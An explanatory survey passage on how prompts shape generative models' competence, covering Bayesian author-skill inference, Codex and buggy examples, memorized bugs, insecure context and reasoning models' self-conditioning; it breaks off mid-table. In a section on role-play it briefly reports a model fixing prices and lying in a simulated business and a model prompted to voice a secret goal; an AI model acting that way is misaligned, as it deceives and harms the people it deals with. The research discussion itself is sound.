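# Conditioning generative models on author skill or target return

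## Why a generative model's competence depends on its prompt

A generative model is a program that produces new text, moves or actions resembling its training data. The most familiar kind is the language model, which takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build up a document. The existing text, which might be a question, half a program or a one-line label, conditions the model, meaning that all later probabilities depend on it. Conditioning determines the topic and style of the output, and can also determine its quality.

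A generative model's competence depends on its prompt because its training data varies in quality. Public code repositories hold the work of professionals, of students and of people who gave up halfway. Training raises the probability that the model gives to whatever the author wrote next, right or wrong. One person usually wrote both halves of a file, so if the first half is full of mistakes, the second half probably is too, and a model that continued it flawlessly would be predicting badly. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) argues that OpenAI's code-writing model Codex should therefore be expected to continue confused code with confused code, even if it can write better code, and reports that Codex did write worse code after buggy examples. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, argues that for text in general,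 training on prediction makes a model realistic rather than correct, which includes predicting people faithfully when they are wrong.

*Effective competence* is how well a model's output does on a task under a given prompt. *Latent capability* is the best performance that prompting, or light training that adds no new ability, can get from the same model. *Elicitation* is the work of closing the gap between the two. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it can do the task with clever prompting or after fine-tuning (further training) on far less data than the original training used.

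Under this definition, a good result proves that a model has a capability, but a bad result proves little because a better prompt may exist, so *Simulators* warns against expecting any benchmark to find a language model's upper limit. It is also not always clear whether training elicits an existing capability or teaches a new one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes models fresh from predictive training as able to write high-quality code but often not doing so, because such code is not always the most probable text. A common view is that later training mostly elicits capabilities the model already has. But the paper also cites an experiment by Donoway and colleagues in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have learned the skill from scratch.

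### A worked example

Suppose three types of programmer wrote a training corpus. Careful authors put a bug in 5% of their functions, ordinary authors in 20% and careless authors in 50%. Careful authors wrote 0.2 of the files, ordinary authors 0.5 and careless authors 0.3. If the prompt gives no hint of the author, a perfect predictor produces bugs at the average rate:

0.2 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 26%

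If the prompt contains three functions from one file, all of them buggy, Bayes' rule gives the revised share of each author type. That share is the type's prior share times the probability that such an author would write three buggy functions, divided by the sum of these products across all types so that the shares add up to one.

- Careful: 0.2 × 0.05³ = 0.000025
- Ordinary: 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.004
- Careless: 0.3 × 0.5³ = 0.0375

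The total is 0.041525, and careless authors account for 90% of it. Averaging the three bug rates with the new weights gives about a 47% chance that the next function has a bug. If the three functions are clean instead, the weights are computed from 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5 rather than the bug rates, and the chance falls to about 17%.

| What the prompt contains | Careful | Ordinary | Careless | Expected bug rate |
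|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 20% | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Three buggy functions | 0.1% | 9.6% | 90.3% | 47% |
| Three clean functions | 36.9% | 55.1% | 8.1% | 17% |
| A trusted "careful author" label | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Bad examples move the estimate more than good ones here. Three bugs raise it by 21 points, while three clean functions lower it by only 9. A bug is ten times as likely to come from a careless author as from a careful one, but a clean function is less than twice as likely to come from a careful author as from a careless one, and only slightly more likely to come from a careful author than from an ordinary one. It would take 19 clean functions in a row to put 90% of the weight on the careful type. Revisions to the estimate must average to zero over everything the prompt might show, so the rarer kind of evidence moves it further. In a corpus where most of the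 work was bad, good examples would be rarer and would therefore move the estimate more.

The expected bug rate is a weighted average of the authors' rates, so it always stays between the best author's 5% and the worst author's 50%. A "careful author" label that the predictor trusted completely would lower the rate to 5% at once, while clean examples lower it gradually. But the predictor may have reason to doubt the label, since anyone can type it at the top of a file. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) stresses that a prompt can supply only observations, never the facts behind them. If careful authors always use the label and a fifth of the others use it too, the label brings the bug rate to 17%, which is no better than the rate after three clean functions. Three buggy functions placed after the label raise the rate to 47%.

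### How closely real models follow this pattern

Real models only approximate a perfect predictor. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the core idea on a toy scale, using an encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents written by three types of simulated author. One type believed one set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both. Andreas trained a small network on these documents without author labels. A simple classifier could then predict the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the samples were consistent with that type. So a network can learn to infer an author's type without labels, at least when there are three types and they differ sharply.

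For larger models, Andreas uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. This rose to 58% with a prompt that presented the answers as the considered work of a "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained anything about the test questions. But the Professor Smith prompt included an explicit statement that the professor wanted to answer truthfully, so some of the gain may come from following a description rather than from inferring an author.

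Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted Bayes' rule to a working chat model, the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the rule in its odds form:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In the programmer example, three bugs raise the odds of "careless" over "careful" from 1.5 to 1,500. Bigelow and colleagues gave a model prompts containing up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the voice of a character, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured how readily it kept answering in that voice. As the number of answers grew, the model's behaviour changed slowly, then abruptly, then levelled off. The fitted formula predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98.

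Evidence added up more slowly than textbook updating predicts for independent examples, as though each further answer partly repeated the earlier ones. In the bug example, if three bugs counted only as much as two, the expected bug rate would be 43% instead of 47%. The characters also differed in attitude, not ability, so the close fit supports this form of updating but doesn't show that models track skill. *Stories in Space* (2026) also treats learning from a prompt as re-weighting hidden concepts by their posterior probability.

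### Asking for better work than any author's

In the example, no prompt can bring the bug rate below 5%, because nobody in the corpus wrote better code than that. Hubinger and colleagues ask what a strong predictor does with a prompt that requires more than any human author could deliver. They tested a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", alignment being the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. GPT-3.5 continued the title with an explanation that there is no single solution, which is what most documents with such a title would say. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, naming a research group in the field, the model wrote a document that claimed to present a full solution. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is impossible to tell whether the new prompt also improved the ideas.

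If no one now living could plausibly have done the work, a predictor may predict that the work falls short, or treat the title as fiction or parody. In that case conditioning fails to bring out an ability the model may well have. They worry more that very strong work may lead the predictor to infer a different kind of author. They point out that an exceptionally strong game of chess meant exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly meant a computer by 2022.

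The programmer example shows how abrupt the switch can be. If we add a fourth source, an AI system that wrote one file in 10,000 and makes one bug in a thousand functions, it has only about 7% of the weight after 100 clean functions in a row. After 200, it has 92%, because even careful humans almost never write 200 in a row without a bug. Chess in 1990 and chess in 2022 differ in the prior share of AI play.

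If the most likely author of a superhuman answer is an AI, asking for one creates a safety risk, because the model has to predict what sort of AI wrote it and some candidates would try to manipulate the reader. Even a poor imitation of such a system could do harm. One remedy Hubinger and colleagues discuss is to try increasingly demanding prompts, measure the results, and stop asking for more once performance stops improving, since further demands add risk without adding ability. Their reasoning assumes a model that behaves much like an ideal predictor with beliefs about who exists in the world. They offered only thin direct evidence, which was that GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI with a line crediting "an AI writer", and they acknowledge that fine-tuning may have biased it towards saying so.

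The 5% floor is also specific to the example, not a limit on generative models in general. It holds when a model picks an author and reproduces that author's error rate. *Simulators* argues that imitation need not stop at the level of the best demonstrator, and cites Decision Transformers, policies that are given a target score and can do well after training on random play. Some chess models also play better than the people whose games they learned from.

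### Three explanations for a drop

A model that does worse after bad context may have inferred that the author is unskilled, but there are two more mundane explanations. First, the model may be copying the specific errors in its context. Language models contain small circuits, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and repeat what followed it. These circuits could carry an off-by-one error from three examples into a fourth without the model estimating anyone's ability. Second, the input may be so unlike the training data that the output gets worse in general, which also requires no inference about the author.

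Experiments can distinguish between skill inference, copying and confusion. If the prompt is full of off-by-one errors, skill inference predicts more of every kind of bug that weak programmers make, whereas copying predicts only more off-by-one errors. Correct code in a bizarre style should hurt performance if the model is confused, but have little effect under the other two explanations. A note that a student wrote the examples and a senior engineer wrote what follows should restore performance if the model is inferring skill. It should do little against copying or confusion, because the same odd tokens are still in the prompt. Larger models should be better at recognizing a weak author, so under skill inference the gap between effective competence and latent capability should grow with scale. Confusion should instead fade with scale, as fewer inputs are unfamiliar.

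Skill inference predicts that a model will improve after good examples, and confusion does not. But such gains are hard to interpret, because good examples also teach the model the format of the task.

Chen and colleagues thought confusion was unlikely to be a large factor for Codex, since the public code in its training data has plenty of bugs like the ones they used. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't replace a control. The best evidence against pure copying comes from *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). Joshi, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on factually unrelated ones. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers cut them to 10%, and training on ordinary quiz questions gave no improvement. Copying can't explain these effects, because a false answer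 about blood types, for example, contains no false claim about the weather for the model to copy. They also found that a classifier given the model's internal state after it had read only the question could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful.

Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false premise, so a model can score well by habitually answering "no", a weakness that Joshi and colleagues partly acknowledge. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well inside the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. The evidence that untruthful training lowers scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthful training raises them.

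The distinction between copying errors and inferring skill is also not sharp. A programmer who misunderstands where a loop ends will make that mistake repeatedly, so a good predictor should assign that error a higher probability than any other. Copying the error is then an inference about the author, but about a narrower trait than skill. The experiments can establish how broad the inferred trait is.

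### How able is a simulated character?

Many prompts name an author, such as a professor, a ten-year-old or a villain. *Simulators* distinguishes the model, which it calls the simulator, from the characters the model produces, which it calls simulacra. The relation is like that between the laws of physics and the things that move according to them. Such a model can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". No prompt can give a character an ability that the model lacks, but a strong model can predict a weak player, so under this theory a character need not be as skilled as the model.

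On one view, a character is only as competent as the prompt implies. A model playing a ten-year-old gets the algebra wrong and performs far below its latent capability. On the other view, a character has the model's full ability, and the role changes little beyond tone and vocabulary. A single mistake rarely shows which view is right. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know this is false and want the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point. An outsider needs to know what the model can do in other settings to interpret a character's error.

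Some recent evidence suggests that models show their full ability even when the prompt calls for less, at least in the case of chat models (language models further trained to act as helpful assistants). *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents stay in character as particular users, reports "capability intrusion", in which a model playing a primary-school pupil spontaneously solves formal algebra. It attributes this to training for helpfulness and accuracy, which leaves models unable to hold back their ability. If that is right, the two views may each fit a different kind of model, with purely predictive models dropping to the level of their context and chat models tending not to.

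The answer affects a common objection to worrying about AI misbehaviour, which is that the model is "only playing a role". This objection is sometimes clearly right about where the behaviour comes from. Marks and colleagues started a chat model's private reasoning with a phrase about concealing its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

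The objection is much weaker as reassurance. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. In a real business, this would have caused real losses, whichever character was responsible. Marks and colleagues also describe a position on which everything a model writes comes from some character. If that is right, the helpful assistant is a role too, and calling the liar a role doesn't make it any less real than the assistant. The objection does affect how often we should expect bad behaviour, since a role needs a prompt that elicits it.

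How dangerous the behaviour is could also depend on the character's competence. A villain with only the skill that fiction gives to villains might well fail at sabotage; *Simulators* notes that ambitious villains in stories predictably fall through some oversight. If the character has the model's full ability, its sabotage will be as skilful as the model's honest work. To find out which is the case, one has to compare how well a model performs the same task in and out of a role.

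## Codex writes worse code after buggy examples

The 2021 paper that introduced Codex included an early test of whether bad code in the prompt leads to bad code in the output. OpenAI made Codex by training language models of up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. Chen and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that they wrote by hand because public repositories already held solutions to many existing ones. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a docstring, which describes in English what the function should do. The model writes the rest and solves the problem if the function passes a set of tests. With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% and a model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2%.

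### Three buggy examples before each problem

Chen and colleagues took 30 of the problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each. A typical prompt opened with three solved problems, picked at random from these 30, and ended with the docstring of a new problem. In one condition all three solutions were correct, in another all three were buggy, and in a third the prompt had no examples. They tested the model on 158 problems at a temperature of 0.2, at which it mostly picks highly probable tokens.

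In one sample prompt, a function should list the planets whose orbits lie between two given planets. The buggy version works only if the first planet is nearer the Sun. For Earth and Mercury it returns nothing, although the docstring gives the right answer, Venus. Another function should sort the letters within each word, but one wrong variable name makes it sort the letters of the whole sentence.

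Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. It also did clearly worse with no examples than with correct ones, perhaps partly because the examples show the format. Format can't explain the gap between correct and buggy examples, because it is the same in both.

Some prompts also contained a comment telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs", which helped only a little. This weak effect is consistent with skill inference. Codex had learned to predict code, not to follow instructions, so the comment was just another line in the file, and it wasn't evidence of a new author. If a file contains three broken functions and a comment asking for correct code, the next function probably still comes from someone who writes broken functions.

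### When worse code counts as misalignment

Chen and colleagues called the result misalignment. They consider a model misaligned if it writes B when the user would prefer A, even though it can write A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B. They offer this as a sufficient condition, not a full definition. It doesn't depend on whether a network has intentions, and it separates misalignment from incompetence, where a model can't solve the problem under any prompt.

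Codex wrote better code for the same problems after correct examples than after buggy ones. This is good evidence that its worse code did not come from a lack of ability.

For the second part, Chen and colleagues did not test whether Codex could tell what the user wanted. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect the instruction to write correct code. That is very likely true, but recognizing a fixed sentence is far easier than recognizing what somebody wants. For prompts without the instruction, the verdict depends on whether the model could work out that a person with buggy code wants working code and not, for example, more broken functions for a debugging exercise. Most people would grant this for a current chat model, but it needed testing for a 2021 model trained only to predict text.

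The test also can't distinguish a model that infers an unskilled author from one that mechanically copies errors from its context, because both would satisfy its two parts equally well.

### The objection that the prompt was unfamiliar

Confusion is a more serious problem for the verdict. If buggy prompts confuse the model, it may be unable to write good code after them, and then the first part of the test fails. Chen and colleagues thought such confusion unlikely because they had modelled their bugs on common ones, in code that compiles and often runs but gives a wrong answer.

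Their sample prompt only partly fits this description. One of its three buggy functions isn't valid Python, because it contains a conditional expression with no "else". The docstrings are also careful and include worked examples with the right answers, and people who write those usually check that their function reproduces them. Each bug might be common by itself, but three such docstrings in a row, each followed by a wrong solution, may be rare even in a very large collection of code.

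Their definition of capability includes whatever a little fine-tuning brings out, so they could have tested whether Codex was still able to write correct code by briefly fine-tuning it on prompts in which correct solutions follow buggy examples. If performance on new problems had recovered quickly, the ability would have been there all along. They report no such experiment, and they don't say which kinds of bug Codex wrote, so copying remains possible too. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) found that Codex adjusts its output towards "anchors" in the prompt and favours output that resembles frequent training examples, which gives some independent reason to take copying seriously.

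### Why a growing gap is hard to interpret

The effect of model size is the best evidence that the buggy examples don't merely confuse the model, since confusion should fade as models improve. Chen and colleagues also considered this effect the most worrying part of the result. They expected the misalignment to persist, and perhaps get worse, with more data, parameters and training. One of the remedies they proposed was to label training code by quality and then ask the model for code with the high-quality label.

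However, a gap in percentage points can grow even if larger models are no more sensitive to bad examples. Suppose buggy examples made every model fail a quarter of the problems it would otherwise solve. Starting from the single-attempt scores above, the 300-million-parameter model would lose 3.3 points and the largest model 7.2. The gap would more than double only because the largest model started with a higher score. Evidence that sensitivity rises with size would need to show that the proportional loss grows too.

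In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) cite the Codex result as an example of inverse scaling, in which models get worse at a task as they get better at predicting text. They class it as "unwanted imitation" of the training data. But they also point out that larger Codex models wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. Only the gap between performance after buggy examples and performance after a clean prompt got worse, so only the gap fits their general definition of inverse scaling.

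They also ran a public contest for tasks with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, and awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. In one winning task, models had to judge whether a bet was wise, after seeing examples in which every wise bet happened to win and every foolish one lost. Smaller models answered at random. Many larger ones picked up the misleading pattern and fell below chance, but GPT-4 did well. Extrapolation is therefore risky, because a trend towards following bad examples more closely can reverse in a stronger model.

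### A bug inside the function itself

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger drop, but from a different kind of experiment. Dinh and colleagues put the bug in the function that the model had to complete, rather than in earlier, finished functions as in the Codex experiment. They took correct HumanEval solutions, reversed one operator (changing a plus to a minus, for instance) and kept the change only if it made the program fail. Then they cut each program off at some line after the change and gave the resulting 1,896 unfinished programs to four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters.

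With the correct opening lines, the models scored 41.1% to 54.9% on pass@1, the share of problems that a single sampled program solves. With the reversed operator, they scored 0.5% to 3.1%. A second set used real mistakes by programming contest users who submitted a wrong program and later a correct one. On that set, the models' scores fell from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3%.

These drops can occur without any inference about the author. In one problem, the function has to report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, and the altered line subtracts each deposit instead of adding it. A good programmer would finish the function by returning "true" if the balance is negative, which works after the correct opening but gives wrong answers after the altered one. To pass the tests, the model has to detect the reversed sign and compensate for it. If it inferred that the author was an expert, it should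 be even less likely to correct for a mistake.

A repair experiment supports this reading. Dinh and colleagues let each model finish the program, then ran an automatic repair tool on the result. Scores on the reversed-operator problems rose to between 22.5% and 25.2%. The tool specializes in small errors such as wrong operators, so in many of these programs the model's own lines were probably fine and the planted bug caused the failure. The tool helped much less on the contest problems, where the mistakes were more varied.

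The models still did better without the code they were given, solving 3.9% to 9.3% of the reversed-operator problems when the opening lines were deleted. Their worse performance with that code is a failure of elicitation, but it isn't evidence that they estimate skill.

### Bugs remembered from training

A model may also write a bug because its training data contained that exact bug. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, collected 546 bugs that programmers had later fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave seven models the code up to the faulty line and compared each model's next line with the buggy and fixed versions. On average, about 151 completions matched or resembled the fix and 149 the bug. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed nearly the same balance.

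For GPT-4o, 83% of the buggy completions matched the historical bug character for character. The share was about 21%, calculated from Guo and colleagues' figures, on a newer collection of bugs from 2021 to 2023, which are less likely to be in training data. Memorization could explain the difference, but the two collections also contain different kinds of program. The measure is also rough because it compares text without running the code.

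Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do*, checked directly what was in the models' training data. They used 16,899 one-statement Java bugs, each paired with its fix, and models trained on Stack-v2, a public code collection. They looked up each version in a compressed index of the collection, a method with a small error rate. The collection contained neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%. They then gave each model the code before the faulty statement and sampled five continuations.

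The models produced the buggy line far more often than the fixed line in all four groups, even when neither version was in the collection. The tendency was strongest when the collection contained only the bug, and including only the fix helped little. But exposure wasn't random. Bugs in the bug-only group had survived for about 14,000 commits (saved changes to a project) before anyone fixed them, compared with about 4,700 where neither version was present. The bugs in the bug-only group may simply resemble correct code, which would make them hard for people to notice and likely for models to produce.

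The preference for bugs on unseen pairs makes some sense, because the pairs come from places where a human programmer wrote the bug. A model that predicts what the author of the preceding lines wrote next should often predict the bug, especially if the mistake is a natural one.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also argue that the models in some sense distinguish correct code from buggy code. In 68% to 79% of pairs, the least probable token in the fixed line was more probable than the least probable token in the buggy line, regardless of which lines the model had seen. But the evidence is much weaker by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a whole line. By that measure, one of the main models predicted the buggy line better in 56% of the pairs where it had seen only the bug, and the fixed line better in 57% of the pairs where it had seen neither.

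Memorized bugs can't explain the Codex result. Chen and colleagues wrote both the problems and the faulty solutions themselves, and a bug memorized in training could also appear after correct examples. Model size also affected memorization differently from the Codex result. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found little difference in memorization between models of 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. Their study is more relevant outside the laboratory, where a coding assistant that writes a bug in a badly written project may be reproducing the next line of memorized code without estimating the programmers' skill.

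### Insecure code around the task

Most recent work on bad surrounding code deals with security. A function can pass all its ordinary tests and still be vulnerable to attack, so researchers can count unsafe code separately from broken code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard*, Pearce (2021) gave GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on Codex, 17 versions of a prompt for one database task. Some versions placed a safe or a vulnerable function above the task, and another changed the author's name. Across all versions, 37% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable.

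*SoK* (2025), a review of security research on code models that also ran experiments, found no significant effect in newer models. It tested six models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 real functions that had once contained a vulnerability. Each model was given either the vulnerable function or the patched one, with the same instructions, and then wrote code. Vulnerable examples raised the rate of vulnerabilities by only 1.0% to 5.5%, and *SoK* concludes that modern models resist picking up flaws from a single example.

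*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did find an effect, using a stricter method. The researchers built 145 tasks from publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they removed the code that had contained the flaw and asked a model to write the missing code, without mentioning security. They ran ordinary tests on the result and then attacked it with a working exploit. In 74 of the tasks, the same project contained another piece of code with the same weakness, which they could include in the prompt or leave out. The table shows how each addition to the prompt changed the share of programs that worked but were open to attack, averaged over three models.

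| What they added to the prompt | Change in working but exploitable programs |
|---|---|
| One insecure example, with the relevant safeguards also in the prompt | +6.3 points |
| One insecure example, in the prompt from the best ordinary search method | +4.8 points |
| Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position | +0.6 points |
| 2,000 to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code at the end | at most +0.9 points |

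The Codex experiment had no control like the irrelevant code, which shows that extra length or clutter doesn't cause the harm. The insecure examples are real code from the same project, so they are hardly unfamiliar. If the example also taught the model how to do the task, part of the rise could come from programs that otherwise wouldn't have worked at all. But the safeguard was in the prompt too, and in those cases the model still failed to apply it properly.

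The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because a small effect that persists in current models fits both sets of results better than no effect. With 200 functions in each group and a vulnerability rate of about 45%, a difference for any one model would have to reach roughly 10 points to be statistically significant, so *SoK* could easily have missed an effect of 6 points. *SoK* also describes as symmetrical a fairly lopsided split over all six models: 287 cases in which a vulnerability appeared only after the vulnerable example, and about 187 in the opposite direction (an average of 31 per model).

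One example is also a weak signal of skill. In the earlier calculation with three types of programmer, the expected bug rate is 37% after one buggy function and 22% after one clean function. That 15-point gap is about half the gap after three functions. A fair comparison with Codex would need several flawed examples.

The result of Yu and colleagues doesn't establish skill inference either. Their insecure examples handled the same kind of input as the missing code and had the same weakness, so a model could go wrong by imitating the closest match. Of the exploitable programs they examined from their main comparison of search methods, 19% closely resembled an insecure example in the prompt. Imitation might even be sensible, since code elsewhere in a project shows how the project does things. A better test would use an example with an unrelated weakness, such as code that lacks a permission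 check when the task is about memory handling. If that also made the new code less safe, copying would be a poor explanation.

Asking for better work helped current models about as little as it helped Codex. Yu and colleagues added a general security reminder to prompts that otherwise contained only the file to be completed. The share of secure programs rose by 1.3 percentage points, but the share of working programs fell by 1.8 points because some of the new code rejected harmless input. Showing the model the project's actual safeguards and the path that untrusted input takes through the code raised the share of secure programs much more, from 12.6% to 24.8%.

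Coding assistants choose much of their own context, and it often includes insecure code. With one common search method, extending the retrieved code from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the share of prompts containing an insecure example from 41% to 90%, while the share of secure programs fell from 16.6% to 14.6%. Agents that explored the project themselves found an insecure example in 43% to 51% of their runs on tasks that had one. Those runs produced working but exploitable code 62% of the time, compared with 48% for the others. The agents' own searches determined which runs encountered insecure code, so some of that difference may come from harder tasks or less careful searches.

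## Reasoning models and agents that see earlier mistakes

Codex answered immediately, with no chance to examine the examples in its prompt. A reasoning model is trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers, so it can check its context and rework a problem, which should make bad context less harmful. The evidence so far is mixed. Reasoning fully protected one family of models from mistakes on earlier steps of a task, but not from a wrong solution to the problem they were solving.

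### A running sum with errors in its history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total and reply with the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

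Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but none kept it up for long without reasoning. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven small and medium models in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Some decline is inevitable. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. It therefore succeeds half the time at a length of

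H = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 98%, that falls to about 34 steps. This calculation assumes constant accuracy, but the accuracy of single turns fell as the runs went on. An early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong, because Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

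The fall in accuracy could come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, small models still did worse than at the start, which must be an effect of length, while the largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed close to perfect. As the share of wrong replies rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily, including for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes *self-conditioning*.

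Copying is a poor explanation here, since each turn needs a new total rather than a repeat of an earlier answer. Confusion doesn't fit well either, because larger models overcame the trouble with long conversations but not the sensitivity to errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest an explanation close to skill inference: a model trained to predict likely text will continue a run of wrong sums with another wrong sum. They compare this to a drift towards a personality that makes errors.

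A narrower inference would also explain the result. The model may learn from the wrong replies only that the reply in this conversation is not the sum, much as it learns a format from worked examples. Switching to a different task at turn 100 would help distinguish the two explanations, because a careless author should be careless at other things as well. Sinha and colleagues also report that self-conditioning increases with model size, but the largest models start at almost 100% accuracy and so have further to fall. The growing gap in the Codex experiment is hard to interpret for the same reason.

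### What reasoning changed

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 however many of the earlier replies were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, and this may weaken the tendency to follow earlier mistakes with more mistakes. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn independently.

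They could not separate these causes, but they noticed that the models' written reasoning did not mention earlier answers. The models may therefore have ignored the bad evidence rather than considered and discounted it. Removing old turns from the context also helped Gemma3 12B, a model without this kind of training. This works for a running sum, where only the latest total matters, but would not help in a task that depends on information in the removed turns.

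Gemma3 models told to think step by step, and shown artificial worked steps in their history, still got worse as the error rate rose. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work, using annotated records of failed runs by AI agents. They estimate that something like it occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These figures are rough because they include agents that kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results, which an agent may do because it has no better idea.

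### A wrong draft of the same problem

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that reasoning models still do worse after seeing a wrong attempt at the same problem, an effect they call *contextual drag*. They tested 11 reasoning models on up to eight sets of problems, covering competition mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. A model either solved a problem from scratch or first saw one or two wrong drafts. When it saw drafts, the prompt instructed it to check each one step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution.

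The drafts came from the three open-weight models (models anyone can download) that did best on each set. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that these three models together had solved at least twice and failed at least twice. This ensures that the problems are neither trivial nor hopeless and that the wrong drafts are plausible. Only 10 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 13 of the 30 from 2025 remained. Each model tried each problem 16 times.

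One wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score on the 2025 problems from 87.5% to 81.7%. On the 2024 problems, it lowered the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, from 51.9% to 17.5%.

The result for GPT-5 is fragile. GPT-5 gave 170 correct answers instead of 182, and a single problem, tried 16 times, could account for the whole difference. It lost about six points on two of the four mathematics sets and almost nothing on the other two. The selection of problems also makes the loss look larger than it would be over a whole exam. If GPT-5 lost nothing on the 17 problems left out, its loss on AIME 2025 would be 2.5 points.

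The evidence is much better for weaker models. GPT-OSS-20B lost between 19 and 38 points on each of the eight sets, two of which have more than 500 problems. Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than four points after one draft. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from 2025, and newer models should lose even less if the pattern holds.

Repeated revision can compound this loss. When GPT-OSS-20B kept revising its previous answer, its accuracy declined from round to round, whereas majority voting over independent answers steadily improved accuracy.

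### Copying the shape of a solution

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to see what the models took from a draft. The player must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to make 24. Every attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The *tree edit distance* between two attempts is the smallest number of points that must be inserted, deleted or relabeled to turn one tree into the other.

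With the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, for example, a wrong draft might be (6 − 2) × 4 + 3 = 19. Swapping the 3 and the 4 gives (6 − 2) × 3 + 4 = 16, which is also wrong but only two edits away. The correct solution, 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) = 24, has a different structure and takes more edits to reach.

Solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote from scratch. The resemblance persisted when Cheng and colleagues removed the prompt's permission to reuse sound ideas, so that permission doesn't fully explain it. This is direct evidence that the models copied the draft's structure, but not that they copied its exact text. A solution can be close to a wrong draft and still be correct, so the test measures reuse but not how much it hurt the models' accuracy.

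### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

The models may not have noticed the errors, so Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to tell the models repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied. The table shows the results on the 13 problems from AIME 2025.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 71.4% |
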